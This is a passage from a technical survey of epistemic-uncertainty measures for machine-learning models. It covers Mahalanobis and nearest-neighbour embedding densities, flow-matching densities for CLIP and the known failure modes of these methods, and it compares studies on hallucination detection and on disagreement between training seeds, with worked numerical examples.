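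Fine-tuning helps produce clusters of this kind. In one of Podolskiy and colleagues' fine-tuned models, the similarity between a request's embedding and its class centre averaged 0.96, while that between different class centres averaged 0. Without labels, the class-conditional formula can't be used, and Podolskiy and colleagues suggest using the distance to the overall mean instead.

### Subtracting a background

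Some features of an input are unusual in ways that have nothing to do with the task. The relative Mahalanobis distance removes part of their effect by subtracting the distance to a broader background set:

$$D_{\text{rel}}(z) = D(z) - D_0(z) .$$

Let the background in the two-dimensional example have mean (0, 0) and variance 4 in both directions.

| Point | Ordinary distance | D, to the reference set | D₀, to the background | Relative distance |
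|---|---|---|---|---|
| A = (3, 0) | 3 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 0 |
| B = (0, 1.5) | 1.5 | 9 | 0.56 | 8.44 |

The reference set and the background vary equally in the horizontal direction, so A's displacement cancels out. B is displaced in the direction where the reference set is unusually narrow, so nearly all of its distance remains.

For classifiers, the 2021 paper by Ren and colleagues uses the whole training set, without its labels, as the background, and takes the smallest relative distance to any class. They tested a network trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, on images from CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 images stood out mainly in the 120 directions with the largest variance. The remaining directions contributed much of the total distance but barely separated the two datasets, and subtracting the background distance nearly eliminated their contribution.

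Text generators have no classes, so in the 2022 paper Ren and colleagues took their background data from outside the task. For a summarizer fine-tuned on BBC articles, they fitted one Gaussian to the embeddings of 10,000 articles and a background Gaussian to those of 10,000 texts from C4, a large collection of English web pages. They scored summaries in the same way, using human-written summaries of BBC articles as the reference set and the model's own summaries of C4 texts as the background. Using the model's summaries meant that they didn't need human-written summaries of web pages. It may also have increased the contrast between the two sets, since a model's summaries of unfamiliar text are more likely to be defective.

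A negative relative distance suggests familiar text and a positive one suggests unfamiliar text, but this is only a rough guide because the formula omits the log|Σ| terms of the two Gaussians. In the example, A has a relative distance of 0, but its density is four times as high under the reference Gaussian as under the background Gaussian. The two densities are equal at a relative distance of log 16, or about 2.77. B is well above that, and its density is 17 times as high under the background Gaussian.

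### Nearest neighbours and the threshold

All of these formulas summarize the data with Gaussians. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, tested the embeddings of an image classifier and found that the individual classes weren't normally distributed. Their method makes no assumption about shape. It scales every embedding to length 1, sorts the reference embeddings by their distance from the new one, and uses the distance to the k-th in the list:

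$$r_k(z) = \lVert z - z_{(k)} \rVert .$$

If the five nearest reference messages are at distances of 0.2, 0.3, 0.35, 0.9 and 1.1, the score for k = 3 is 0.35, the distance to the third nearest. A ball around the new point with radius r_k, the distance to the kth nearest reference point, contains k of the n reference points. The density there is roughly k/(nV), where V is the volume of the ball, so a smaller radius means a higher density.

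The choice of k affects which inputs look familiar. With k = 1, one stray reference message can make a strange input look familiar. With k = 50, a tight group of only 40 messages about one condition will look unfamiliar, because the fiftieth neighbour has to come from outside the group. Sun and colleagues used k = 50 for CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images, and k = 200 for CIFAR-100, after trying values from 1 to 5,000.

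Practitioners set the threshold so that a large share of familiar data, typically 95%, passes, which requires no unfamiliar examples. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) computes such a threshold from the reference set. With 1,000 reference points and a 5% error rate, it sorts their k-th neighbour distances in ascending order and uses the 950th as the threshold. For a two-dimensional Gaussian, the threshold can be calculated exactly. The share of points with a squared Mahalanobis distance above t is e^(−t/2), so a 5% false alarm rate gives t = 5.99. This threshold flags point B but not point A.

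The threshold is safer when set on familiar examples left out of the fit. A fitted distribution follows its own points too closely, especially with many dimensions and few examples, so new familiar messages tend to be farther from it than the messages used to fit it.

### Deep Deterministic Uncertainty

Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, combine a density with the classifier's own probabilities. After training, they run the training set through the network once and fit a separate Gaussian to each class y, with its own mean and covariance. The density of a new embedding is the weighted sum

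$$q(z) = \sum_y q(y)\, \mathcal{N}(z;\, \mu_y, \Sigma_y) ,$$

where q(y) is the share of training examples in class y and 𝒩 is the Gaussian density. This is a Gaussian mixture. A low q(z) indicates high epistemic uncertainty, and the entropy of the classifier's output measures aleatoric uncertainty.

A user should check the density first. If it is low, the entropy means little, because a network's prediction on an unfamiliar input can have low or high entropy more or less by chance. If the density is high, low entropy suggests a clear case and high entropy suggests an ambiguous one. The vague headache message should have high density and high entropy.

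Mukhoti and colleagues prove that the mixture that best describes where embeddings lie is generally not the one that best predicts their classes, so they take class probabilities from the classifier's output layer instead of the mixture. They also constrain the network during training to prevent feature collapse, in which unfamiliar inputs get the same embeddings as familiar ones.

Typical inputs with the same class-conditional distance can have very different densities under the mixture. Suppose self-care messages have a variance of 0.25 in both directions and emergencies, which are more diverse, have a variance of 4. A message at the centre of either class has a class-conditional distance of 0. But the emergency class spreads its probability over a larger area, so if the classes are equally common, the density at its centre is 16 times lower than at the self-care centre. If 90% of the messages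 are self-care and 10% are emergencies, it is 144 times lower. A single density threshold would flag far more emergencies than self-care messages, even if the classifier handles both equally well.

### A learned density for images and captions

Gaussians poorly fit the embeddings of models such as CLIP, which embed images and captions in the same space. CLIP scales every embedding to length 1, so all the points lie on the surface of a sphere. Ju, Nautiyal and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification for Pre-trained VLMs via Riemannian Flow Matching*, learn a density directly on that surface. Their method, REPVLM, trains a small extra network and doesn't change the vision-language model.

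The extra network learns a flow that carries points scattered evenly over the sphere to the places where real embeddings lie. Each training step picks a random point z₀ on the sphere, a real embedding z₁ and a time t between 0 and 1. Let θ be the angle between the two points, and let u be the vector of length 1 that gives the direction in which the shortest path from z₀ to z₁ sets out. The position on that path at time t is

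$$z_t = \cos(t\theta)\, z_0 + \sin(t\theta)\, u .$$

The network takes z_t, the time t and a marker c for image or text as input, and learns to predict the velocity along the path. After many training steps, it has learned an average velocity v for every position and time.

To score a new embedding, the method follows the flow backward from t = 1 to t = 0 and adds up how much the flow spreads nearby points apart, a quantity called the divergence:

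$$\log p(z \mid c) = -\log(\text{area of the sphere}) - \int_0^1 \operatorname{div} v(z_t, c)\, dt .$$

The uncertainty score is −log p(z | c). For example, points spread evenly around a circle of radius 1 have a density of 1/(2π), or 0.159, and a score of 1.84. If the flow squeezes an arc of length 2 evenly into an arc of length 0.5, the density there is four times as high and the score falls to 0.45. If it stretches an arc of length 0.5 evenly to a length of 2, the density is a quarter as high and the score rises to 3.22.

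Ju's team found that five backward steps were enough. These steps take 0.55 billion operations per input, compared with 9.25 billion for computing the embedding.

When CLIP classifies a photograph, it compares the image's embedding with those of phrases such as "a photo of a cat" and picks the closest. REPVLM then adds the scores of the image and the chosen phrase. A successor, which Nautiyal, Ju and colleagues (2026) present in *GeoFlowVLM*, learns the joint density of images and captions:

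$$-\log p(\text{image}, \text{phrase}) = -\log p(\text{image}) - \log p(\text{phrase} \mid \text{image}) .$$

The second term can flag an odd combination of familiar parts. Kitchen photographs and giraffe captions are both common, but a kitchen photograph that CLIP labels "giraffe" is suspicious. If the density of the giraffe phrase is 20 times lower given a kitchen image than it is overall, the joint score is log 20, or about 3, higher than the sum of the separate scores.

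### Why low density might mean missing knowledge

Mukhoti and colleagues start from the requirement that epistemic uncertainty should be high for an input the model has never seen and fall when that input joins the training data. A density-based measure of uncertainty meets this requirement, because adding a point raises the density around it. If the two-dimensional reference set has 100 points and we add ten copies of B, the mean moves toward B and the vertical variance grows from 0.25 to 0.41. B's squared distance therefore falls from 9 to 4.5, and the density at B rises almost eightfold.

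Density also gives a sensible result in Young's example of the hidden bit. All the training data come from X = 0, so the density at X = 1 is zero, and it stays zero no matter how many more labels from X = 0 are added.

Nautiyal and colleagues give a statistical argument. Consider a simple predictor that averages the labels of nearby training examples. With n examples and a density of p(x), the number within a small neighbourhood of volume V is about n p(x) V. If individual labels have variance σ², the variance of the average is roughly

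$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n\,p(x)\,V} .$$

If clinicians split evenly between two classes, the variance of their labels, σ², is 0.25. The standard error of an estimate of that split is then 10 percentage points with 25 neighbours and 25 points with four. This error comes from too little data, so more examples reduce it.

But a neural network does more than average nearby data points. It may have learned a rule that holds far from the data, as with the electronic component that is almost certain to fail at 500 °C. The statistical argument is therefore an analogy, as Nautiyal's team says.

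Ju and colleagues try to connect density to large networks more directly. They define epistemic uncertainty as the amount by which an input's embedding would vary across all the weight settings that are plausible given the training data. This differs from the mutual information of an ensemble, which measures disagreement about the answer. Their argument has three links:

- If small changes to the weights barely move an embedding, the embedding varies little across plausible weight settings. This follows from a standard linear approximation.
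- Embeddings should be stable in this way where training data are dense. The mathematics of training guarantees only a condition averaged over all the data, and the authors rely on the smoothness of networks for the rest.
- Dense regions of embedding space should correspond to dense regions of the training data. They assume this on empirical grounds and describe a proof as an open problem.

The authors present the chain as motivation for the score, not as a formal identity. The last link seems the weakest because it fails wherever a network maps unfamiliar inputs close to familiar ones.

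Postels and colleagues add that an unfamiliar input should have high epistemic uncertainty only if the model performs worse on it, so low density should not always mean high uncertainty. The density of the raw inputs can't reflect how well a model performs, because it is the same for every model. The density of the embeddings might, since it depends on the model.

### The reference set decides what is unfamiliar

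For a classifier trained from scratch, the natural reference set is the whole training set. A foundation model's pretraining data may be too large to process and are often unavailable, so researchers substitute a smaller set. Ju and colleagues used samples of a million image-caption pairs, including one sample from LAION-2B, which contains about two billion pairs. Nautiyal and colleagues used a million pairs from Conceptual Captions and note that their score measures distance from that set, not from the model's pretraining data.

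The same problem affects the triage classifier. BioBERT's pretraining data may include hundreds of articles about a drug that none of the 700 labelled messages mention. A detector fitted to those messages could flag the drug as unfamiliar, although the model has learned a good deal about it. The detector can also make the opposite error, treating material as familiar because it appears in the reference set even though it was absent from pretraining.

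Researchers have chosen very different reference sets. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026) compared 46 uncertainty scores and used 1,000 training queries from each benchmark to fit the scores that needed a reference set. The SATMD method in *From Signals to Transfer* uses only tokens from correct answers, and *LPDS* compares each problem with variations that the model solved.

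| Reference set | Example | A high score means that the input or answer is unlike |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning data | Podolskiy and colleagues | The task examples the model trained on |
| Queries from the same benchmark | Agnimo and colleagues | Other queries in the benchmark |
| Correct answers or solved problems | *From Signals to Transfer*, *LPDS* | Earlier successes |
| A sample of web images and captions | Ju and colleagues | That sample of the web |

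When the reference set consists of correct answers, the detector tests for signs that an answer is wrong, so it may flag even a familiar kind of question if the model usually gets it wrong.

Changing the reference set can reverse a ranking. If the two variances in the two-dimensional example are swapped, A's squared distance rises from 2.25 to 36 and B's falls from 9 to 0.56, although neither the model nor the embeddings have changed. Feng and colleagues' Swahili conversations were a real case of this kind, where adding 20 reference examples stopped most of the false alarms. A lower score after such an addition therefore doesn't show that the model has learned anything. To test that, one would have to train the model on the new examples and check whether its answers improve.

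Ju and colleagues also warn that density can't reliably distinguish rare items from items the model represents poorly. Their score can help remove poor-quality items from a training collection, and it flagged items such as blurred images and nonsensical captions. But images of an underrepresented group may also lie in a sparse region, even if the model represents them well. They recommend human review of flagged items when fairness or safety is at stake, because automatic removal would make rare examples even rarer.

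## What embedding density detects and what it misses

Distance in embedding space works best when unfamiliar inputs come from a plainly different domain. In *Is Fine-tuning Needed?* (2023), Uppaal, Hu and Li used distances between embeddings from pretrained language models, without fine-tuning, to tell apart the two text collections in each of eight pairs. They called the models "near perfect" when the two collections came from different domains. In many cases the detector flagged every unfamiliar text while accepting 95% of the familiar ones.

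Smaller changes are harder to detect. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) tested image classifiers with ImageNet, a large photograph collection with 1,000 classes, as the familiar data. It set the threshold so that 95% of familiar images passed, then measured the share of unfamiliar images that also passed. This share is the miss rate, which papers on this topic usually call the false positive rate. For ConvNeXtV2-B, a strong classifier, the Mahalanobis distance missed 1.4% of nature photographs from the iNaturalist collection, 30.4% of pictures of textures, and 53.8% of the images in SSB-hard, whose classes resemble those of ImageNet.

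These misses have several causes. A network can give different inputs the same embedding, irrelevant directions can mask the useful ones, and the length of an embedding can distort its distance from the training data. A model can also be wrong about a subject it has learned a lot about, in which case the input's embedding may not be unusually far from the training data.

### Feature collapse

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a network that classified small photographs of airplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy. When they gave it photographs of dogs, the Mahalanobis distance separated them from the familiar images with an AUROC of only 0.537, barely better than guessing, because the dogs' embeddings almost entirely overlapped the cats'.

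Feature collapse occurs when a network gives different kinds of input nearly the same embedding. A network trained to separate cats from airplanes and trucks can rely on fur or a face, which dogs also have. Training didn't reward it for representing what distinguishes cats from dogs. Suppose, to simplify, that the embedding is a single number for furriness and that cats and dogs both get about 0.9. Snout length would separate them, but the embedding doesn't include it, and no formula applied to the embedding can recover it.

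A better distance therefore can't fix the problem, but different training might. Mukhoti and colleagues' constraint limits how close together the network can map different inputs. It must be applied during training, so it can't help someone who downloads a finished model. Müller and Hein note that attempts to add Gaussian mixtures like Mukhoti's to already trained classifiers have so far failed at ImageNet scale.

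Li and colleagues estimated how much error comes from collapse by training an "oracle", a linear classifier that distinguishes embeddings of familiar images from those of unfamiliar ones. A real detector would never have this training data. They tested the oracle on held-out embeddings. If it reaches an AUROC of 0.90, they count the remaining 0.10 as error that no method based on those embeddings can remove.

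Some detection methods can outperform a linear oracle. Suppose one-dimensional embeddings place familiar inputs around 0 and split unfamiliar ones evenly between −5 and +5, and each cluster has a standard deviation of 1. A linear classifier can only rank the points from left to right, which gives an AUROC of 0.5, whereas distance from the mean gives more than 0.99. The oracle therefore provides an estimate of the best achievable performance rather than a strict limit. In practice, the best of six existing detection scores consistently fell short of it.

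This error fell only slowly as models got larger. Li's team compared twelve image models on ImageNet-OOD, a set of images from classes that are not in ImageNet. The largest model, ViT-G/14 DINOv2, was trained on an internet-scale image collection, and its oracle still had an error above 5%.

### A few useful directions among hundreds

A distance can also miss a difference that the embedding does contain. Suppose familiar embeddings vary independently in every direction with a standard deviation of 1, and unfamiliar embeddings vary the same way but are shifted by 3 in one direction. If the embedding has only that direction, the squared distance from the familiar mean has an AUROC of 0.97. If it has 768 directions, the squared distance averages 768 for familiar inputs and 777 for unfamiliar ones, with a standard deviation of about 39 in both groups. The AUROC falls to 0.56 because random variation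 in the other 767 directions is much larger than the 9 that the shift adds to the average.

Li and colleagues measured this effect by choosing the directions with hindsight. They ran a principal component analysis on familiar and unfamiliar embeddings together and kept the leading 32, 64, 128 or 256 directions, whichever gave the best result. Across four ImageNet classifiers, this raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 points on average. For the two vision transformers, it nearly closed the gap to the oracle.

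A user can't copy this procedure without examples of the unfamiliar inputs, and examples of one kind may not help detect another. In one of the vision transformers, the 32 directions chosen for ImageNet-OOD improved detection of its images but made detection of textures and iNaturalist images significantly worse.

The relative Mahalanobis distance is supposed to cancel the irrelevant directions, and it did so when Ren and colleagues tested it on small photographs. But it must use familiar data alone to estimate which directions are irrelevant. In Li's vision transformers, it barely improved detection or even made it worse. Müller and Hein found a similarly small effect across 44 image models, with an average miss rate of 41.8% for the relative distance and 42.5% for the plain one.

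Fitting the familiar data more accurately can even make detection worse. Li's team fitted the Gaussians used to compute the class-conditional distance to the embeddings of an ImageNet classifier. They then deliberately worsened the fit by moving the covariance matrix step by step toward the identity matrix, which treats all directions alike. Detection of ImageNet-OOD images improved steadily as the fit to familiar images declined.

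*Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (Chen, Kur and colleagues, 2026) tries to find useful directions in language models without using any unfamiliar examples. It uses a sparse autoencoder, an extra network that rewrites an embedding as a much longer list of features, nearly all of them zero. For some of the models, the autoencoder turns an embedding of about 4,096 numbers into about 16,384 features, of which roughly 100 are active for a typical input.

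One of their two methods groups safe inputs into clusters, keeps the features that are active most often, and measures the distance from a new input to the nearest cluster centre using only those features. The other adapts the autoencoder slightly to each cluster and measures how badly it reconstructs a new input. Chen's team compared how well both methods and the plain Mahalanobis distance detect unsafe inputs. They also trained a linear probe, a simple classifier applied to embeddings, on labelled safe and unsafe examples. The values are AUROC scores.

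| Model | Mahalanobis distance | Sparse, cluster distance | Sparse, reconstruction | Linear probe with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 1.5B | 0.756 | 0.762 | 0.794 | 0.982 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.892 | 0.914 | 0.896 | 0.993 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 0.913 | 0.937 | 0.912 | 0.972 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.914 | 0.915 | 0.917 | 0.993 |
| GPT-oss 20B | 0.843 | 0.900 | 0.919 | 0.990 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.901 | 0.856 | 0.904 | 0.983 |

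Sparse features improve detection, but mostly by a little. The better of the two methods beats the Mahalanobis distance by between 0.003 and 0.076. Which method is better varies by model, and a user without unsafe examples would have no way to tell. On Gemma 4, the cluster distance is clearly worse than the plain Mahalanobis distance.

The labelled probe is much like Li's oracle. Its high scores show that the embeddings contain nearly all the information needed to detect unsafe inputs, so the other methods fall short mainly because they don't identify which differences matter. The test also measures detection of unsafe inputs rather than missing knowledge. A question about explosives can be far from the safe reference set even if the model has learned a great deal about them.

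### Embeddings of unequal length

The class-conditional Mahalanobis distance assumes that the classes form Gaussian clouds with the same spread. In high dimensions, this implies that the embeddings within a class have nearly equal lengths. For example, points from a 1,024-dimensional Gaussian with a mean of zero and a variance of 1 in each direction have an average length of about 32 and rarely differ from that by more than 2. Müller and Hein found that the lengths vary far more than this in many image models, both within classes and between them.

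In those models, the distance depends partly on the embedding's length. Suppose a class is centred at (3, 0) with a variance of 1 in both directions. The embeddings (1, 1.73) and (5, 8.66) point in the same direction, but the second is five times as long. Their squared distances from the class centre are 7 and 79. In SwinV2-B, one of the models Müller and Hein examined most closely, images with short embeddings got small distances and images with long embeddings got large ones, whether or not the images were familiar.

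This explains why a plain black image can pass as familiar. It produces weak activations, so its embedding is short. Müller and Hein ran 17 tests with artificial images that should be easy to reject, and counted a test as failed if at least 10% of the images were accepted as familiar. The Mahalanobis distance failed 5 tests on ConvNeXtV2, 10 on SwinV2 and 14 on a version of CLIP.

Mahalanobis++ addresses this by dividing every embedding by its length before fitting the Gaussians and before scoring. All three models then passed all 17 tests. Across the 44 image models, the average miss rate fell from 42.5% to 34.9%. On NINCO, whose makers had removed images of familiar classes, it fell by 10.9 percentage points on average, and from 58.2% to 31.3% for SwinV2-B.

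Normalizing made the results worse for three of the 44 models. Two of these were vision transformers whose training had already produced embedding lengths that needed little correction. Normalizing is probably a good default for anyone who uses a Mahalanobis distance on an image classifier, since it takes almost no extra computation. Even with normalization, about a third of the unfamiliar images passed as familiar.

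### Is distance the wrong thing to measure?

Li and colleagues argue more broadly from their experiments that knowing whether an input's embedding is far from the training embeddings is different from knowing whether the input comes from a different source. A distance measures the first, but the user wants to know the second. They argue that no small change to the distance formula will make it show whether the source is different.

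Their simplest example has one dimension. Familiar inputs have a mean of 0, unfamiliar inputs have a mean of 2, and both have a standard deviation of 1. Distance from the familiar mean gives an AUROC of 0.855. Ranking the inputs from lowest to highest gives 0.921, because an input at −2 is far from the familiar mean but is even less likely to be unfamiliar than one at the mean. Choosing the second ranking requires knowing on which side the unfamiliar inputs lie. The ideal signal that Paplhám and colleagues derived requires the same information, because it divides the density of the unfamiliar data by that of the familiar data, and a density fitted to the reference set provides only the denominator.

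The right level of detail also depends on what the user wants to detect. If a reference set is half cats and half dogs, with 10 cat breeds and 1,000 dog breeds, all equally common within their species, an accurate density by breed would make every dog look 100 times rarer than every cat. That density is useless to someone who wants to detect pictures that show neither animal.

Training the classifier with an extra class for "anything else" works only if the examples in that class resemble the unfamiliar inputs it receives later. Li's team trained a network on keyboards and porcupines and used cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". The network correctly put bottles and cans in the extra class but did poorly on hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines.

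The argument is a convincing warning against treating distance as a guarantee, but it is a weaker reason to stop using distance, because any detector built without examples of the inputs it should flag has the same limitation. A detector that flags over 98% of iNaturalist images can still be useful.

Feature collapse should be milder in pretrained language models. Predicting the next word across a broad range of text requires distinguishing cats from dogs to some extent, so the embeddings probably keep much more information than those of a three-class image classifier. Li and colleagues also call extensive pretraining a useful intervention. The problem of irrelevant directions, however, does seem to carry over to these models, judging by the gap between the Mahalanobis distance and the labelled probe in Chen's experiments.

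Li's one experiment with a language model is inconclusive. It used BART, fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and tested the classifier's confidence rather than any embedding distance. At least 95% of the examples from an outside dataset, SNLI, were classified as familiar. But SNLI uses the same task with sentences taken from image captions, so many of BART's confident answers may have been correct.

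Pretraining also creates a problem that Li's three-class classifier doesn't have. ImageNet-OOD consists of images from ImageNet-21k, a larger collection that some developers use for pretraining. Including ImageNet-21k in a model's pretraining made it much better at separating ImageNet-OOD from ImageNet but barely changed its accuracy. Li and colleagues measured this with a confidence score, but richer embeddings should also improve a distance-based score. The supposedly unfamiliar images became easier to flag because the model had learned more about them, whereas a measure of epistemic uncertainty should flag images less readily as the model learns about them.

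### Wrong answers about well-known subjects

A language model can give a wrong answer because it has learned a lot about a subject. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that completes "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago". Obama and Chicago often appear together in the training text, and the same association would produce a correct answer to a question about where he studied. For an obscure person, the model has no such association, so it may produce a plausible city instead.

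Cheang's team sorted errors into these two kinds. They gave 12,293 factual prompts to LLaMA-3-8B, blocked the flow of information from the words naming the subject, and measured how much the probabilities of possible answers changed. They called an error "associated" if the change was larger than the average for correct answers, and "unassociated" otherwise. The model gave 3,506 correct answers and made 1,406 associated and 7,381 unassociated errors.

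The team then tried to separate each kind of error from correct answers. They trained probes on three sets of internal signals: embeddings of the subject, attention from the last word to the subject, and embeddings of the last word. They also tested the probability of the answer and the subject's popularity on Wikipedia.

| Signal in LLaMA-3-8B | AUROC for associated errors | AUROC for unassociated errors |
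|---|---|---|
| Subject embedding | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Attention to the subject | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Last-word embedding | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Answer probability | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Subject popularity | 0.48 | 0.87 |

Every signal detected unassociated errors well and associated errors poorly, both in the first model and in a second, Mistral-7B. The embeddings of correct answers and associated errors largely overlap, because the model produces both by recalling what it has learned about the subject. Cheang and colleagues conclude that internal states mainly reflect this recall and contain little information about whether the answer is true.

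None of these signals is a density, so the experiment tests density only indirectly. But the probes were trained on labelled examples of correct and wrong answers, and the best one still reached only 0.69. A density fitted without labels seems unlikely to do much better.

The result is partly encouraging for epistemic uncertainty, because the probes detect unassociated errors well and these look most like missing knowledge. Associated errors resemble the triage classifier's mistake about jaw pain, which was a confident wrong answer on a familiar input. They are also more common on popular subjects, which people are more likely to ask about. From the least popular third of subjects to the most popular third, associated errors rose from 1% of prompts to 14%, while unassociated errors fell from 94% to 34%.

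Two details in the same study are awkward for distance-based detectors. In the middle layers, embeddings of the subject were about 5% shorter for unassociated errors than for correct answers. Müller and Hein's normalization would discard that difference, which is a weak sign of missing knowledge. (They tested only image models, where length was mostly a nuisance.)

Unassociated errors also lie close together. At layer 25, their last-word embeddings had an average cosine similarity to one another of about 0.5 (1 means the same direction), compared with about 0.2 among correct answers and among associated errors. Cheang and colleagues explain that an obscure subject contributes little to the embedding, so the shared wording of the prompts dominates it. A density fitted to all of the model's answers could therefore be highest around those based on the least knowledge, making them look the most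 familiar.

### Opposite results for language models

Agnimo and colleagues tested how well 46 uncertainty scores, including distances on whole answers, detected four kinds of failure in three language models, for a total of twelve settings. The Mahalanobis distance and its relative version were each among the five worst scores in ten settings. Robust density estimation was among the five worst in seven.

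| What the score had to detect | Mahalanobis distance | Relative distance | Best score overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims that a supplied text doesn't support | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.69 |
| Wrong short answers to factual questions | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.75 |
| Long answers with too little factual support | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.65 |
| Accepting an invented thing as real | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.73 |

These are AUROC values averaged over the three models. Agnimo's team suggest that a false answer doesn't have to look unusual, because the same model generates it in the same way as a true one. That would explain values near 0.5 but not 0.27, which means that wrong answers were usually closer to the reference set than right ones.

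The choice of reference set is probably part of the reason. Agnimo and colleagues fitted the distances to each task's own answers, both right and wrong, and wrong answers were usually the majority. In the last task, Llama 2 7B failed to reject the invented thing in 1,928 of 2,000 cases. If the reference answers were similar, the rare correct response, a refusal, would be an outlier.

Length may explain the result in the first task. The embedding of an answer was an average over its tokens, and averages over more tokens vary less. If tokens varied independently, the squared distance of a 200-token answer would be, on average, a quarter of that of a 50-token answer. Longer answers also contained more unsupported claims, so a distance that favours long answers would tend to favour answers with unsupported claims. For Llama 2 13B, the share of answers with such claims rose from 27% in the shortest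 fifth to 85% in the longest.

Vazhentsev and colleagues got much better results in *Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models*. They also found that distances for whole answers don't work, with a prediction-rejection ratio near or below zero on most of their eleven datasets. Their method starts, like SATMD, from the average token distance at each layer, with only good answers as the reference set. It condenses these averages to ten numbers and adds the probability of the whole answer. A linear regression, trained on answers with known quality, then turns these numbers into one uncertainty score.

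When this method used the relative distance on Llama 3.1 8B, it reached a prediction-rejection ratio of 0.816 on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, compared with 0.405 for the probability of the answer alone. On grade-school math problems, the ratios were 0.642 and 0.380. The method added less than 8% to the computing time, whereas methods that sample several answers added at least 315%.

The distances didn't always explain the method's success. On trivia questions, the full method scored 0.702, but the answer's probability alone scored 0.687, and a regression on the distances alone scored only 0.394. On news summaries judged for factual consistency, the full method scored 0.016, while a simple average of token probabilities scored 0.242.

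The two studies used different tasks and models, but they differ more in what their scores measure. Agnimo's distances measure how typical an answer is of the model's answers to that task. Vazhentsev's method builds its reference set from good answers, and this choice alone raised the ratio by 0.2 to 0.3 on medical questions and on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. The regression then learns from labels how to weight each distance, so it can give a layer a negative weight if wrong answers tend to lie closer to the reference set there. Reversing a score with an AUROC of 0.27 raises it to 0.73, which would have beaten every other method in Agnimo's first task, but one needs labels to know that the score should be reversed.

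Vazhentsev's score therefore measures similarity to correct answers more than familiarity. This makes it useful for withholding bad answers, but a high score doesn't show that the model lacks data on the subject.

If this reading is right, the method should get worse when the labelled answers come from other tasks, and it mostly did. Vazhentsev and colleagues trained it on all their datasets except the one they tested it on. They did the same with a hybrid score, which uses a separately tuned rule to combine the distance regression with the answer's probability. The table shows prediction-rejection ratios for Llama 3.1 8B.

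| Test dataset | Answer probability alone | Regression, trained on the same dataset | Regression, trained on others | Hybrid, trained on the same dataset | Hybrid, trained on others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical questions (MedQUAD) | 0.356 | 0.575 | 0.304 | 0.506 | 0.355 |
| Misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 0.277 | 0.353 | 0.122 | 0.308 | 0.283 |
| Science questions (SciQ) | 0.582 | 0.542 | 0.598 | 0.653 | 0.644 |
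| Multiple-choice exam (MMLU) | 0.405 | 0.816 | 0.681 | 0.609 | 0.770 |

On medical questions and misconceptions, the regression did worse than the answer's own probability, and the hybrid did about as well as it. Both still did better than that probability on the exam, where the hybrid oddly improved when its training data came from other tasks. A developer who can label a few hundred answers from the intended task has good reason to try the method, since 200 to 500 examples worked nearly as well as several thousand on most datasets. The method is less dependable as a warning on kinds of questions that nobody has labelled.

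All the models in these two studies are small and fairly old. Agnimo's team used Llama 2 and Mistral models from 2023 with 7 to 13 billion weights, because the human labels for the first task covered answers from only a few models. Vazhentsev's team used models with 7 to 9 billion weights, mainly Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 from 2024. Cheang's results for popular subjects suggest that larger models may make fewer errors from missing knowledge, so that a larger share of their errors comes from misleading associations. That would make wrong answers harder to detect by distance.

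## How disagreement between training seeds is measured and what it reveals

Distance in embedding space depends on a reference set, and a badly chosen set can reverse the signal. Seed divergence compares several models trained with different seeds, so it needs no reference set. Researchers hope that the models agree where the training data determined the answer and disagree where chance determined it.

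### Labels and probabilities

For a classifier, the simplest measure is the share of model pairs that choose different labels. If M models vote and n_k of them choose class k, this share is

$$D = 1 - \frac{\sum_k n_k(n_k-1)}{M(M-1)} .$$

Suppose five triage models classify the same message, three as "self-care" and two as "schedule a visit". Of the 10 pairs of models, three agree on self-care, one agrees on a visit and six disagree, so D, the share of pairs that disagree, is 0.6. With a 4 to 1 split D would be 0.4, and with all five in agreement it would be 0.

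Agreement over a whole test set can be high just because one answer is common. If two models each label a random 90% of messages "self-care", they will agree on about 82% of them by chance (0.9² + 0.1²). Cohen's kappa, the measure used in *PolyPythias*, subtracts this chance agreement from the observed agreement and divides the result by its maximum possible value. If two models each use the label for 90% of messages but agree on 91% of all messages, their kappa is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.5.

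Votes don't reflect how confident each model is. Two measures that use the models' probabilities are the variance across models in the probability given to a class, and mutual information, which is the epistemic term of the entropy decomposition.

| Probability of "self-care" from five models | Pairs that disagree | Variance | Mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.52, 0.51, 0.51, 0.49, 0.48 | 0.6 | 0.0002 | 0.001 |
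| 0.95, 0.90, 0.90, 0.10, 0.05 | 0.6 | 0.171 | 0.585 |
| 0.99, 0.95, 0.90, 0.70, 0.55 | 0 | 0.028 | 0.142 |

The first row could be the vague headache message. All five models give the labels nearly equal probabilities, so tiny differences decide the vote. Counting labels makes this row look as uncertain as the second, where the models really do disagree. In the third row, the vote is unanimous, but the models' confidence varies widely. Probabilities are therefore better for finding missing knowledge, if the developer can get them.

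### Answers in free text

For free text, an evaluator has to compare meanings instead of labels. They can collect an answer from each model, have a person or another language model group the equivalent answers, and apply the pair formula to the groups. If three models give versions of "see a doctor today" and two give versions of "wait a few days", D is again 0.6.

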